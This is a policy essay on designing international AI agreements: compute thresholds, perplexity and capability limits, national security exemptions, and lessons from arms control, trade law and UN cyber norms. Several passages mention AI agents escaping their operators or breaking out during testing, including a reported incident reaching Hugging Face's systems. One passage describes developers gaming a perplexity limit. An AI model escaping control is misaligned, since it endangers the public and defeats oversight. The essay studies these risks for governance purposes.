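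The protests grew in May 2015, when the US Commerce Department proposed requiring licences for exports to every country except Canada. Google said it might need thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of licences. Later that year Hewlett-Packard withdrew from a contest in Tokyo where researchers demonstrate new flaws. The department shelved its proposal, and American negotiators went back to the other members to change the text.

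In December 2017 the members exempted technical knowledge exchanged for vulnerability disclosure (reporting a flaw to those who can fix it) or for responding to a cyber incident. They also narrowed the wording about operating and communicating with intrusion software to "command and control". The United States' version of the controls took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original decision.

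In effect, the members fixed their list by adding purposes to it. The Arms Trade Treaty, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 2013, combined a list with purposes from the start. It lists conventional weapons and, as the Stimson Center explains, requires exporters to consider what the buyer is likely to do with them. For example, a state may not approve a transfer that would contribute to genocide or to attacks on civilians.

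A list of AI models or training techniques would probably work less well than the 2013 control. An AI agent that finds flaws so that a company can repair them does the same things that worried the researchers, and developers replace their models within months. Advanced chips are better suited to a list because they are physical objects with measurable performance, but listing them would control only who gets them, not how owners use them.

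### Protecting targets

Another approach is to restrict what states may attack rather than the technology itself. The UN norms on critical infrastructure, proposed by a group of government experts in 2015, do this and also protect the emergency teams that respond to cyber incidents. Negotiators therefore did not have to define a cyber weapon, and intelligence agencies could keep their tools. The Stimson Center likewise favours regulating behaviour and outcomes over technologies, which also avoids rewriting the rules whenever the technology changes.

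On 23 December 2015, the same day the General Assembly called on states to follow the norms, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. The United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. The norms were voluntary, so the attack may be stronger evidence against voluntary norms than against rules that protect particular targets. A binding rule would still have to define what counts as critical, and national definitions can be broad. One of the 16 sectors the United States classes as critical includes hotels and stadiums.

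A rule that protects certain targets from attack does nothing about an intruder who enters a power company's network and waits there without damaging anything. The approach is even weaker against loss of control, because an AI agent that escapes its operators may damage a hospital network that no government chose to attack. For AI, such rules could restrain deliberate military use, but they would do little to prevent accidents or stop dangerous models from spreading.

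### Using training compute as a trigger

A threshold on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model, can apply before anyone causes harm. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* includes both initial training and later fine-tuning in this total, and counts a combined multiplication and addition as two operations. A treaty would have to specify these rules, since counting the pair as one operation could nearly halve the total.

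The basic calculation is simple:

operations = number of chips × operations per second per chip × seconds of training

If 25,000 chips each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second for 10⁷ seconds (about 116 days), the total is 10²⁶ operations. A developer can calculate the total before training starts, and most universities and small firms never come near that total. The European Union's AI Act sets extra duties for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's SB 53 uses a threshold of 10²⁶.

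A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute goes much further. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring between 10²² and 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone can already download, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so the ban would have covered it.

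The main weakness of a compute threshold is that developers keep learning to do more with less. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), estimated that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If that continues, the operations needed to reach a given level of ability after t years are:

C(t) = C(0) / 6ᵗ

| Years from now | Operations for the same ability | Chips needed to train for 116 days |
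|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 25,000 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 4,200 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 690 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 120 |

The last column does not account for any improvement in chips, so it probably understates the change. The sixfold rate is also uncertain, but a slower rate would only delay the problem. At threefold a year, the figure would still fall to 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two years.

A threshold of 10²⁶ training operations would catch some frontier models and miss others. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer operations than that to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Our World in Data's highest estimate for any model is about 9.4 × 10²⁶, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. About half of the notable models in the database behind that estimate have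 no compute figure, and many of those are the newest leading ones.

The pseudonymous commenter backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called Anthropic's disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters, because unmonitored clusters may soon be powerful enough to be dangerous. A reply pointed out that the disclosure said "most", so Anthropic's strongest models may have used more than 10²⁶. That is a fair correction, but drafters still face much the same problem if the next generation can match those models with less compute.

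The obvious response is to lower the threshold. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the company had recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs for large developers since June 2026, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. At a sixfold annual gain, a tenfold cut makes up for only about 15 months of progress. If states kept cutting, the agreement would soon cover clusters owned by universities, hospitals and defence laboratories.

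Scher and colleagues accept that models trained at the limit they propose would keep improving, so they would also restrict research into better algorithms. This would close the gap in principle, but it has a serious drawback. The agreement would then cover what scientists investigate and publish, including some of the work in military laboratories, as well as large, visible machines.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, likewise expects AI to keep improving under a compute ceiling, because better data and algorithms would still help. Finke imagines states raising the ceiling in steps as they become better prepared for the risks. But even a fixed ceiling allows more capable AI over time as efficiency improves.

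A fixed ceiling on computation could still slow frontier AI development, since even a developer with better algorithms would get further with more computation. The ceiling is a much less reliable way to identify dangerous models.

### Measuring capability instead

If efficiency is the problem, negotiators could try to measure what a model can do. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposes using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Lower perplexity is better. Developers hide the next word or word fragment in a passage and record the probability the model gave to the right answer. They average the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities to get the loss, L, and perplexity is eᴸ. For example, a model that always gives the right answer a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8.

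A commenter quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) considers perplexity much better than compute alone because it reflects better algorithms as well as more computation. Pachocki suggested that developers adopt common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. OpenAI's leaders endorsed the idea on 30 November 2026, but they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

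Kaplan welcomed the proposal but raised three objections. One is that developers calculate perplexity after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text, so it doesn't measure what the model gains from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which it practises tasks and receives rewards for doing them well. The Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives Kaplan's examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

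Comparisons between companies are unreliable because each measures loss on its own text. But Anthropic's models show the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. Kaplan works for a competitor of OpenAI, but Pachocki also acknowledged that perplexity leaves out advances made after pretraining.

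Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily cheat by changing the training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. Suppose a developer builds a model that never uses the letter Z. The model assigns a probability of zero to every Z in the test, so its perplexity is infinite and it appears hopeless, even though it could be brilliant at everything else.

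An auditor would notice the missing letter, but subtler tricks could be hard to tell from ordinary changes in method. To catch them, auditors might have to read the training code and data, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets. A measure that looks simple could therefore run into the trade-off between transparency and security.

The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to make a model behave in ways its developers did not intend. This is a serious risk if perplexity is the only limit. Larsen and colleagues still think such a limit would be better than nothing if a reasonable third party applied it, because states or companies could improve it later. They also warn that researchers would keep discovering better algorithms that they were not yet allowed to use, so capabilities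 could jump if the limit ended or a company broke it.

Kaplan would track several other things alongside perplexity, including a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. These are closer to what governments fear, but harder to express as a single number. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI ability has units of equal size, as a thermometer does. This matters most for an agreement on how fast AI may improve, because a fixed limit on capability only requires a way to tell whether a model has exceeded it.

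Tests of specific dangerous abilities can determine which AI models an agreement covers. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some developers name in advance the abilities they would consider intolerable without safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. States could do the same. This kind of threshold remains useful as algorithms improve, because a model that can help a novice make a weapon is equally dangerous however little computation it took to train.

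Tests can become useless, though, once models pass nearly all of them, because the results no longer show what the models cannot do. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026) describes how models have passed one test after another that developers once cited as evidence of safety. Test results also come only after the model exists, when someone may already have stolen or misused it.

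### Comparing the options for AI

An AI agreement could limit training runs, models with dangerous capabilities, specific uses or the release of model weights. The ratings below are rough and assume the agreement has no exemption for defence.

| What the agreement limits | Clarity | Durability | Defence work it touches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs above a compute threshold | High, once states agree how to count | Low | Large military runs at first, and smaller ones if the threshold falls |
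| Models with tested dangerous capabilities | Medium, because results depend on the test | Medium, because tests need replacing | Little for biological weapons, a great deal for cyber operations |
| Specific uses | High for a few narrow uses, low for broad ones | High | Almost none for biological weapons, a great deal for targeting |
| Release of model weights | High for the act of publishing, lower for which models count | Medium | Little, because armed forces have few reasons to publish their models |

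Rules on specific uses of AI come closest to a purpose rule. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement was short and nonbinding, but it will not go out of date when models become more efficient. It was also easier for both sides to accept than a general limit on AI in military planning, which would affect far more of what their armed forces do.

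Defence ministries may favour limits on releasing model weights because they could keep their own models without disclosing anything about them. Publication is also easy to detect and almost impossible to reverse. But many leading open-weight developers are Chinese, so Beijing might see the limits as aimed at its companies. Open models also have defensive value, as Z.ai's did in the Hugging Face incident. States would still need a capability test or a compute threshold to decide which models were too dangerous to publish.

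These options work better together. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans toxic chemicals based on their intended purpose and separately lists the ones that states must declare and open to inspection. When attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury in 2018, Novichoks were not on the lists, but using one as a weapon was already illegal. Members added Novichoks to the lists the following year.

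An AI agreement could similarly ban a few purposes that no government openly defends, such as helping terrorists make biological weapons. Compute and capability thresholds would then determine which developers have to report their work or test their models. If a threshold became outdated, some models would escape those duties, but the ban would still apply. States would not have to address every AI risk in one agreement. The Stimson Center recommends separate instruments for separate cyber threats. Under that approach, governments could agree on biological misuse while still arguing about which hacking tools to keep.

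## Writing the national security clause

A government can accept an agreement's scope and still want to exempt its defence ministry. Drafters have met this demand in four main ways: excluding security work from the start, letting a state invoke an exception when it needs one, covering everything but protecting secrets during inspections, or covering everything but letting a state leave if its security requires it. Small differences in wording would change how much AI work each approach covers.

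### Excluding security from the start

The Council of Europe (2024) opened the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. This binding treaty requires its parties to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Article 3 has separate rules for public authorities, companies, national security and defence.

Public authorities and companies acting on their behalf must follow the convention. For all other companies, each party declares whether it will apply the convention's principles or take "other appropriate measures", which can be voluntary. Norway chose the principles and Ukraine chose other measures, so the same company could have legal duties in Norway and a voluntary code in Ukraine.

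A party "shall not be required to apply" the convention to activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", but it may still choose to apply it to its intelligence service. Either way, the activities must respect international law, including human rights law, and the country's democratic institutions. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls the clause a "blanket exemption", and the European Commission (2025) describes national security activities as excluded. Both mention the human rights condition, but these descriptions make it easy to overlook that a party may choose to apply the convention.

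A shorter clause, with no conditions, excludes "matters relating to national defence" from the convention. The Council of Europe's explanatory report (2024) traces this wording to the organisation's statute, which keeps defence out of its work. The negotiators may therefore have had little choice about defence, but the statute did not require them to exempt national security as well.

The explanatory report also gives a narrow reading of the national security exemption, in which the exemption applies "only if and insofar" as an activity relates to national security. On this reading, the convention still covers ordinary police work, and it covers a dual-use system to the extent that its owner intends it for other purposes. But the exemption applies to any type of entity, including a private contractor, and the report is not an authoritative interpretation of the convention.

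The larger weakness is that no outsider checks how a party uses the exemption. Parties report only on how they apply the convention to public authorities and companies. They appoint their own oversight bodies, and they settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice. A government that reclassified a surveillance system as national security work would not have to report the change.

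In October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Israel and Japan, but not China or Russia. Only the European Union had ratified, in May 2026. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so at least three of the four ratifications still needed had to come from member states.

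The EU's AI Act has a narrower exclusion. Under Article 2(3), as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 2*, the Act does not apply to AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The Act therefore still covers a system with one military customer and one civilian customer. According to the accompanying explanation, in the Future of Life Institute's *Recital 24*, the supplier of such a mixed system must comply, although the armed forces' own use of it is excluded. If someone puts a military system to civilian use, even temporarily, the Act applies to it. The EU amended other parts of Article 2 in July 2026, through the regulation in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), but did not change this clause.

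The EU AI Act's military exclusion mentions AI systems but not AI models, while the research exclusions in the same article mention both. The Act's duties for the largest developers apply to models, so on a literal reading a company could not avoid them by pointing to a military customer. A government might answer that the Act also leaves member states' national security powers untouched, and a court would have to decide how far that protects the company.

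The AI Act's national security exclusion may also be too wide for EU law. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the EU's Court of Justice held that the national security exception covers only what governments do themselves. Once a government imposes duties on private companies in an area that EU law covers, EU law applies. The AI Act's exclusion covers companies as well as governments, and Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024) argues that this contradicts the ruling, so a future judgment might narrow the exclusion. The court also distinguishes national security from public security, partly by how serious the threat is, a test that a developer can hardly apply before it sells a system.

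The United Nations has excluded military AI even from the work of bodies with no binding powers. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) created a scientific panel of 40 experts that summarises AI research once a year and a Global Dialogue on AI governance that meets annually for up to two days. Both mandates are "limited to the non-military domain".

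That limit widened during the negotiations. The second draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), applied the word "non-military" only to the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement that called for the two bodies. In the third draft, the resolution itself "does not touch" military AI. The fourth draft extended the limit to everything the panel and the Dialogue do, and the General Assembly adopted that wording without a vote.

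The mandate excludes military AI but does not mention intelligence or national security. The panel could therefore probably study how AI helps criminals break into networks, and perhaps how it helps spies. It would have more trouble studying a model that escaped from a military laboratory, though the danger to civilians might be the same. The UN General Assembly dealt with military uses in a separate resolution, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2024). The Assembly can revisit the two bodies' terms in its session that starts in September 2027.

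### Letting a state invoke an exception

Trade law starts from the opposite end. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a 1947 treaty that is now part of World Trade Organization (WTO) law, covers goods that matter to defence as well as all others. But Article XXI lets a state depart from the rules for the sake of its security. Under paragraph (a), it may withhold any information whose disclosure it considers contrary to its essential security interests. Under paragraph (b), it may take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect those interests, provided that the action falls into one of three categories:

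- it relates to nuclear materials;
- it relates to trade in arms, or in goods that directly or indirectly supply a military establishment;
- the state takes it in time of war or another emergency in international relations.

The words "which it considers" could mean that a state is the only judge of its own claim. No WTO panel ruled on this until 2019. Russia had restricted road and rail traffic from Ukraine through Russia to Kazakhstan and other countries, and Ukraine complained. Russia argued that the panel had no power to examine the matter because Russia had invoked Article XXI.

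The panel in Russia – Traffic in Transit disagreed, and divided the clause into parts a state can judge for itself and parts it cannot. A panel can decide whether an emergency exists, because that is a question of fact. Armed conflict or a serious crisis between states counts as an emergency, but an ordinary political or economic dispute does not. A state may define its own essential security interests, but it must do so in good faith and explain them well enough to show that they are genuine. The further the situation is from war, the more the state has to explain. The measure it takes must also have a plausible connection to those interests. If it does, the state alone decides whether the measure is necessary.

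Russia won the case because its relations with Ukraine since 2014 plainly amounted to an emergency. The panel's test is therefore not very demanding for a state in a real conflict, and mainly rules out the use of security as a pretext.

The United States rejects even this much review. It told the 2019 panel that a state's invocation of Article XXI settles the matter. In December 2022, other panels found that American tariffs on steel and aluminium were not a response to an emergency in international relations. The United States rejected the rulings and appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has been unable to hear cases since 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of new members. The rulings therefore have no legal effect. If an AI agreement borrowed the 2019 panel's test, the United States would have to consent to a kind of review it has refused for decades, even over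 goods far less sensitive than frontier AI.

### Covering everything

The Chemical Weapons Convention has no national security exemption. It binds armies as well as companies, but under its rules on "managed access", the host of an inspection can shield secrets unrelated to compliance. However, the 1998 US law implementing the convention allows the president to refuse any inspection that might threaten national security, a veto that the convention does not give any state. Even if drafters keep an exemption out of a treaty, a member may therefore put one into its own law.

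Article X of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, lets a state withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have endangered its "supreme interests". The state makes this decision alone, but it must give three months' notice to the other members and the UN Security Council and describe the events. By contrast, any party to the Council of Europe's AI convention can leave on about three months' notice without giving a reason, even though the convention already exempts parties' national security work.

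North Korea showed how a state can exploit a right to withdraw. It gave notice that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in March 1993, after inspectors asked to visit two suspicious sites, and suspended the notice one day before it took effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving at once, arguing that it had already served nearly all of its notice period. It tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. The withdrawal clause gave other governments a clear warning, but North Korea kept the materials and knowledge it had acquired as a member.

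### One data centre under each clause

Suppose a company rents 25,000 chips in a data centre for 116 days to train a model using 10²⁶ operations. Another 15,000 chips in the same data centre run a defence ministry's own AI models. The company plans to sell its model to hospitals and banks, and the ministry has ordered a copy that it will retrain to find flaws in foreign networks. The host state belongs to an imagined agreement that requires it to report every training run above 10²⁵ operations and have the resulting model tested.

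| Security clause | What the agreement covers | Who decides | How abuse would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excludes work "related to" security | Not the ministry's chips. The company's run is open to argument | The host government | Barely, because nobody reports excluded work |
| Excludes work "exclusively" for security | The company's run, but not the ministry's chips or its retrained copy | The host government, unless a court can review it | A model goes on sale without a report |
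| Exception the state may invoke | Everything until the state invokes it | The state, with a panel checking the circumstances if members accept one | The state invokes it often or gives vague reasons |
| Full coverage with protected access | Everything, including the ministry's chips | Inspectors gather evidence and the members judge it | The host refuses or restricts visits |
| Full coverage with withdrawal | Everything until the state leaves | The state | The state gives notice, or others catch it cheating |

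The company's training run shows a gap in the Council of Europe's approach. The convention covers a dual-use system insofar as its purpose is civilian. This is workable for uses, because an official can list which ones are military. But a training run produces a single set of weights for every customer, so nobody can report the hospital's share of the run and keep the ministry's share secret. A drafter has to decide whether a mixed run counts as civilian or military, and a clause that exempts only "exclusively" military runs treats it as civilian.

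A government could get around that word by having the ministry order the model for itself and release it to the company later. Under the AI Act, the model would come within the rules once it had a civilian use, but by then the training would be over. In *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* (Besliu, 2026), Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital rights group EDRi objects that regulators who start at that stage cannot fully examine how developers collected the data or trained the model. The delay would be worse for an agreement on loss of control, because a model can escape during training or testing.

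Both European texts also largely exclude research and development before release, whether or not the work is for defence. The convention still covers testing that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, and the AI Act still covers testing in real-world conditions. An agreement that copied these exclusions could miss the whole training run. The OpenAI agent that reportedly reached Hugging Face's systems did so during testing.

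If the agreement borrowed from the GATT instead, the host state could probably bring the whole data centre under the exception for goods that directly or indirectly supply a military establishment. Paragraph (a), which lets a state withhold information, would be an even bigger problem. That right is secondary in trade law, where the main duties concern tariffs and quotas, but in an agreement whose main duty is to report, it would let a state withhold what it had promised to provide. A drafter who wants a GATT-style exception should therefore omit paragraph (a) or limit it to details such as the ministry's data and the purpose of its work.

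Protected access would cover the most while the state remained a member. The ministry could hide its files from inspectors, but it would have to show in some other way that its 15,000 chips were not training an unreported model. If those chips ran at the same speed as the company's, they could pass the 10²⁵ threshold in about 19 days.

The effect of a withdrawal clause depends on how quickly a state can act once it has left the agreement. Suppose the agreement also capped training at 10²⁶ operations, and the host gave 90 days' notice in order to exceed the cap. If it waited until the notice period ended and then used all 40,000 chips to train a model with twice that many operations, the run would take about 145 days, so other states would have nearly eight months from the notice to respond. With 400,000 chips, the run would take about two weeks, leaving them little more than the notice period.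 The NPT's three months' notice may be far too short for AI, or an agreement may have to limit how many chips a state can gather while it is still a member.

### Whether to exempt security at all

Supporters of exemptions argue that important states would not join without them. The UN negotiations partly support this, since governments insisted on a military exclusion even for a panel that only summarises research. SecurityWeek's *The AI Convention* describes the Council of Europe's exemptions as "necessary to satisfy multiple nations". A limited agreement could still cover companies, which develop most frontier models, and members could extend it later.

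But a national security exemption does not guarantee that states will join. More than two years after the Council of Europe's convention opened for signature, it had one ratification, and neither China nor Russia had signed. This is weak evidence against exemptions, because a treaty on human rights and democracy would probably not have attracted those two governments anyway. The Chemical Weapons Convention is better evidence, since it has 193 members and no exemption. But its members agreed to give up a weapon that most of them could do without. Few governments see AI in general that way, though governments may see particular uses of it that way.

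Supporters also point out that other rules already apply to military AI. The AI Act's recital describes international law as the more appropriate framework for it, and Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify tells Besliu that defence systems already have to meet procurement and certification standards. These rules constrain armed forces, but the law of war mainly concerns how they fight, and procurement standards are meant to ensure that the buyer gets a system that works. Neither gives a neighbouring country much assurance that a ministry's experimental model will stay under control.

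The main case against exemptions is that they leave out of an agreement the organisations whose work matters most. By July 2025, four leading American developers had contracts with the Department of Defense. If an agreement excluded everything "related to" national security, the US government could plausibly claim that much of their work fell outside it. The exemption would also cover more work as governments took AI more seriously. If the US government now treats AI safety itself as a national security matter, as Xiao believes, even a safety test could count as exempt.

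An exempt copy of a model may also be more dangerous than the public version. Besliu reports that Anthropic resisted pressure from the Pentagon to remove safeguards against using its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. If a company gave in to such pressure, a defense ministry would have a version with fewer restrictions than the public one, and under an exemption no other country would learn of it.

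In partial reply, the Verfassungsblog essay suggests that the AI Act's exclusion might have little practical effect. Security agencies often depend on commercial suppliers, and a supplier with both civilian and security customers may not want to build one system that follows the rules and another that doesn't. This is plausible for a small agency buying office software, but less convincing for a defence ministry that can offer hundreds of millions of dollars for a special version, especially since making one may only require retraining an existing model.

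How much harm a national security exemption does depends on the risk. It would do little harm to an agreement against helping terrorists make biological weapons, because defence ministries have no legitimate reason to do that. They therefore don't need an exemption, and the BWC has none. An exemption would do much more harm to an agreement on loss of control, since a military model could escape as easily as a commercial one. It could also worsen each side's fear that its rival is ahead, because each would suspect the other of moving its best work into exempt programmes.

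Nuclear safeguards offer a compromise for cases where states will not accept full coverage. Under the standard agreement that NPT members without nuclear weapons sign with the International Atomic Energy Agency, a state may take nuclear material out of inspection for a military use that the treaty allows, such as a submarine reactor. The state must tell the agency, promise not to make weapons with the material, and keep the agency informed of how much is outside inspection. The agency has no right to classified knowledge of the military activity. Inspections resume once the material returns to civilian use.

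An AI agreement could similarly let a state exempt its defence ministry's 15,000 chips if it declared the number and promised not to use them for a banned training run. Other governments would not learn what the chips were doing, but they would notice if the number rose to 150,000. The comparison is imperfect because uranium in a submarine stays there for years, while an operator can move a computing job between exempt and inspected chips in minutes. The declared number would be of little use unless someone could check that the exempt chips stayed separate from the inspected ones.

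## Choosing between a treaty, a political commitment and criminal-law cooperation

A state could declare its exempt chips in a ratified treaty or in a statement by two presidents after a summit. In cybersecurity, governments have tried voluntary norms for every state, a one-sentence promise between two rivals, and binding treaties requiring them to police private hackers. Their record suggests that states accept binding duties much more readily when those duties mainly restrict others, such as private hackers.

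### What the legal form changes

A treaty usually needs domestic approval. In the United States, two-thirds of the Senate must consent to a treaty, whereas a president can make a political commitment alone. A political commitment is therefore quicker to make, but the next president can drop it just as easily.

An agreement's legal force does not determine how closely anyone checks compliance. The Biological Weapons Convention is a treaty but has no inspectors. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was a political commitment under which the International Atomic Energy Agency closely monitored Iran's nuclear plants. Because the deal was not a treaty, the United States could leave it in 2018 without going through a treaty's withdrawal procedure. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, by Wan, Tefera and colleagues, examined 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found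 that nearly 40% had no oversight. A drafter who wants inspections therefore has to negotiate them separately, whatever form the agreement takes.

Some opponents of an AI agreement doubt that a binding one would constrain both sides, though a political commitment would be at least as easy to evade. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), writing for the National Institute for Public Policy, argue for example that China has taken the benefits of trade agreements while using its power to avoid their enforcement.

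### Voluntary norms at the United Nations

The UN's cyber talks began with a resolution that Russia tabled in 1998, meant to start negotiations on a treaty covering the use of information technology in international conflict (Cristiano and Broeders, 2020, *Cyber Norms and the United Nations*). RUSI's *UN Norms*, an essay from a British defence think tank, attributes the proposal to Russia's wish to constrain the United States in a military technology where Russia was far behind. The proposal did not win consensus. American sceptics now suspect China of the same motive over AI.

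The UN turned instead to small groups of government experts, who could adopt a report only if all of them agreed. According to RUSI, the first group, in 2004, failed because of American opposition. The 2013 group agreed that international law applies in cyberspace, and in 2015 experts from 20 states agreed on 11 voluntary norms.

Most of the 11 norms are about cooperation and self-protection. Under them, states should help one another pursue criminals, protect their own critical infrastructure, encourage people to report software flaws responsibly and answer requests for help. Only a few norms restrict what a state's own hackers may do. The main one is that states should not damage critical infrastructure through cyber activity "contrary to [their] obligations under international law". States disagree about what international law prohibits in cyberspace, so they also disagree about what this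 norm prohibits.

That vagueness helped the experts to agree. *Back to Square One*, a paper from the CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia, suggests that part of the success in 2015 came from "skilfully veiled phrasing". The United States had wanted to mention Article 51 of the UN Charter, which recognises a state's right to defend itself against armed attack. Other states blocked any mention of the article or the words "self-defence", according to The Cipher Brief, a national security news site.

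The next group tried to be more explicit and failed in June 2017. The European Society of International Law traces the failure to paragraph 34 of the draft report, which covered self-defence, humanitarian law (the rules on how to fight a war) and countermeasures (otherwise unlawful steps that a state may take in response to another state's breach). The Council on Foreign Relations reported at the time that American negotiators wanted to start explaining how these rules apply to cyber operations, while others thought it was too early. According to The Cipher Brief, Russia and China feared that the United States would use such a text to justify retaliation.

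CFR's *The Death of the UN GGE Process* records two explanations of the breakdown. The first is that the experts had agreed on about 95% of the report until Cuba refused to compromise at the last moment. The second is that China, Russia and the United States saw conflict in cyberspace so differently that the talks were bound to fail. The second seems more convincing, because states had already blocked the same subject two years earlier, and the last 5% was the part that would have affected what armed forces could do.

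In 2018 the General Assembly set up two processes, another small expert group and a working group open to every state. Both adopted reports by consensus in 2021, according to *Regular Institutional Dialogue* (2026), a study by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. A second open working group then met from 2021 to 2025. Its chair, Gafoor (2025), warned delegations the day before the group's deadline that the path to consensus was "extremely narrow" and asked them not to request more changes.

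States adopted the report on 11 July 2025, as the Stimson Center recounts. It reaffirmed the 11 norms and the application of international law, and it replaced the temporary groups with a permanent body, the Global Mechanism. States left almost all the difficult issues for that body to discuss. According to Digital Watch's *Opening of the session*, a group led by Nicaragua had called for legally binding agreements. The group did not get them, and two proposed new norms also failed.

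States could not agree even on a voluntary checklist of steps for carrying out the cybersecurity norms they already had. Digital Watch's *UN global mechanism on cybersecurity* explains that several states doubted one list could suit every country. RUSI describes some of the steps as minimal, such as acknowledging receipt of another state's message.

The Global Mechanism held its first substantive meeting in July 2026. Delegations warned that AI automates the search for software flaws and makes attacks easier for people with few resources, according to UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*. They also argued about which outside organisations could attend and whether the chair could choose who leads its discussion groups. The norms do not mention AI, and RUSI suggests the new body could correct this.

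Negotiators reached agreement on the UN cyber norms partly by routinely excluding espionage and dealing with offensive operations only in general terms, because, in RUSI's judgement, no major power would renounce such operations. The norms are still useful. Every UN member has endorsed them, so a government that attacks a power grid in peacetime breaks a standard it has accepted. But states took 17 years to agree on 11 voluntary norms and another 10 to agree on a permanent forum for discussing them. An AI agreement negotiated at that speed would be out of date long before it was finished.

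### The 2015 pledge between the United States and China

Two governments can move much faster. On 25 September 2015, Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to give its companies a commercial advantage. In November the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, endorsed much the same promise.

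The pledge was not legally binding, and it left both countries free to spy for national security. A few months earlier, the United States had discovered that hackers had stolen the records of more than 21 million people from the government's personnel office. American officials blamed China, but the pledge would not have prohibited that theft, because a foreign intelligence service would want such records.

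FireEye, an American security company, published the best-known count of what happened next. Its June 2016 report covered 72 groups that the company suspected of working from China or in China's interest. FireEye saw about 60 active intrusions by these groups in February 2013 and fewer than 10 in May 2016.

It would be easy to credit the pledge with this fall of more than 80%. But FireEye dated the start of the decline to the middle of 2014, more than a year before the two presidents met. Several things had happened by then or were under way:

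- In February 2013 another security company, Mandiant, published detailed evidence against a hacking unit of the Chinese army.
- In May 2014 the United States charged five Chinese officers with stealing from American companies.
- Xi was reorganising the armed forces and pursuing corrupt officers, which probably made it harder for military hackers to sell their services on the side.

In the summer of 2015 the Obama administration was also preparing sanctions, and that pressure may have produced both the decline and the pledge. Xi may have promised to stop something he had already decided to reduce, in which case the promise required little of him. The pledge could still have helped by committing him publicly and giving American officials something specific to complain about, but the counts can't be used to separate its effect from those of other causes.

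The theft also did not stop completely. CrowdStrike, another American security company, reported in October 2015 that hackers it linked to the Chinese government had tried to break into seven technology and pharmaceutical companies since the pledge, starting the day after it was announced.

Accounts differ on how long the pledge lasted. RUSI writes that it collapsed after a few months, when Chinese hackers resumed commercial spying and the United States did not object. FireEye's figures show no return to the old volume by May 2016, though a low volume does not prove compliance. In November 2018 a senior official of the US National Security Agency publicly accused China of breaking the pledge. The next month the United States charged two men, alleging that they had worked with China's Ministry of State Security to steal from more than 45 technology companies.

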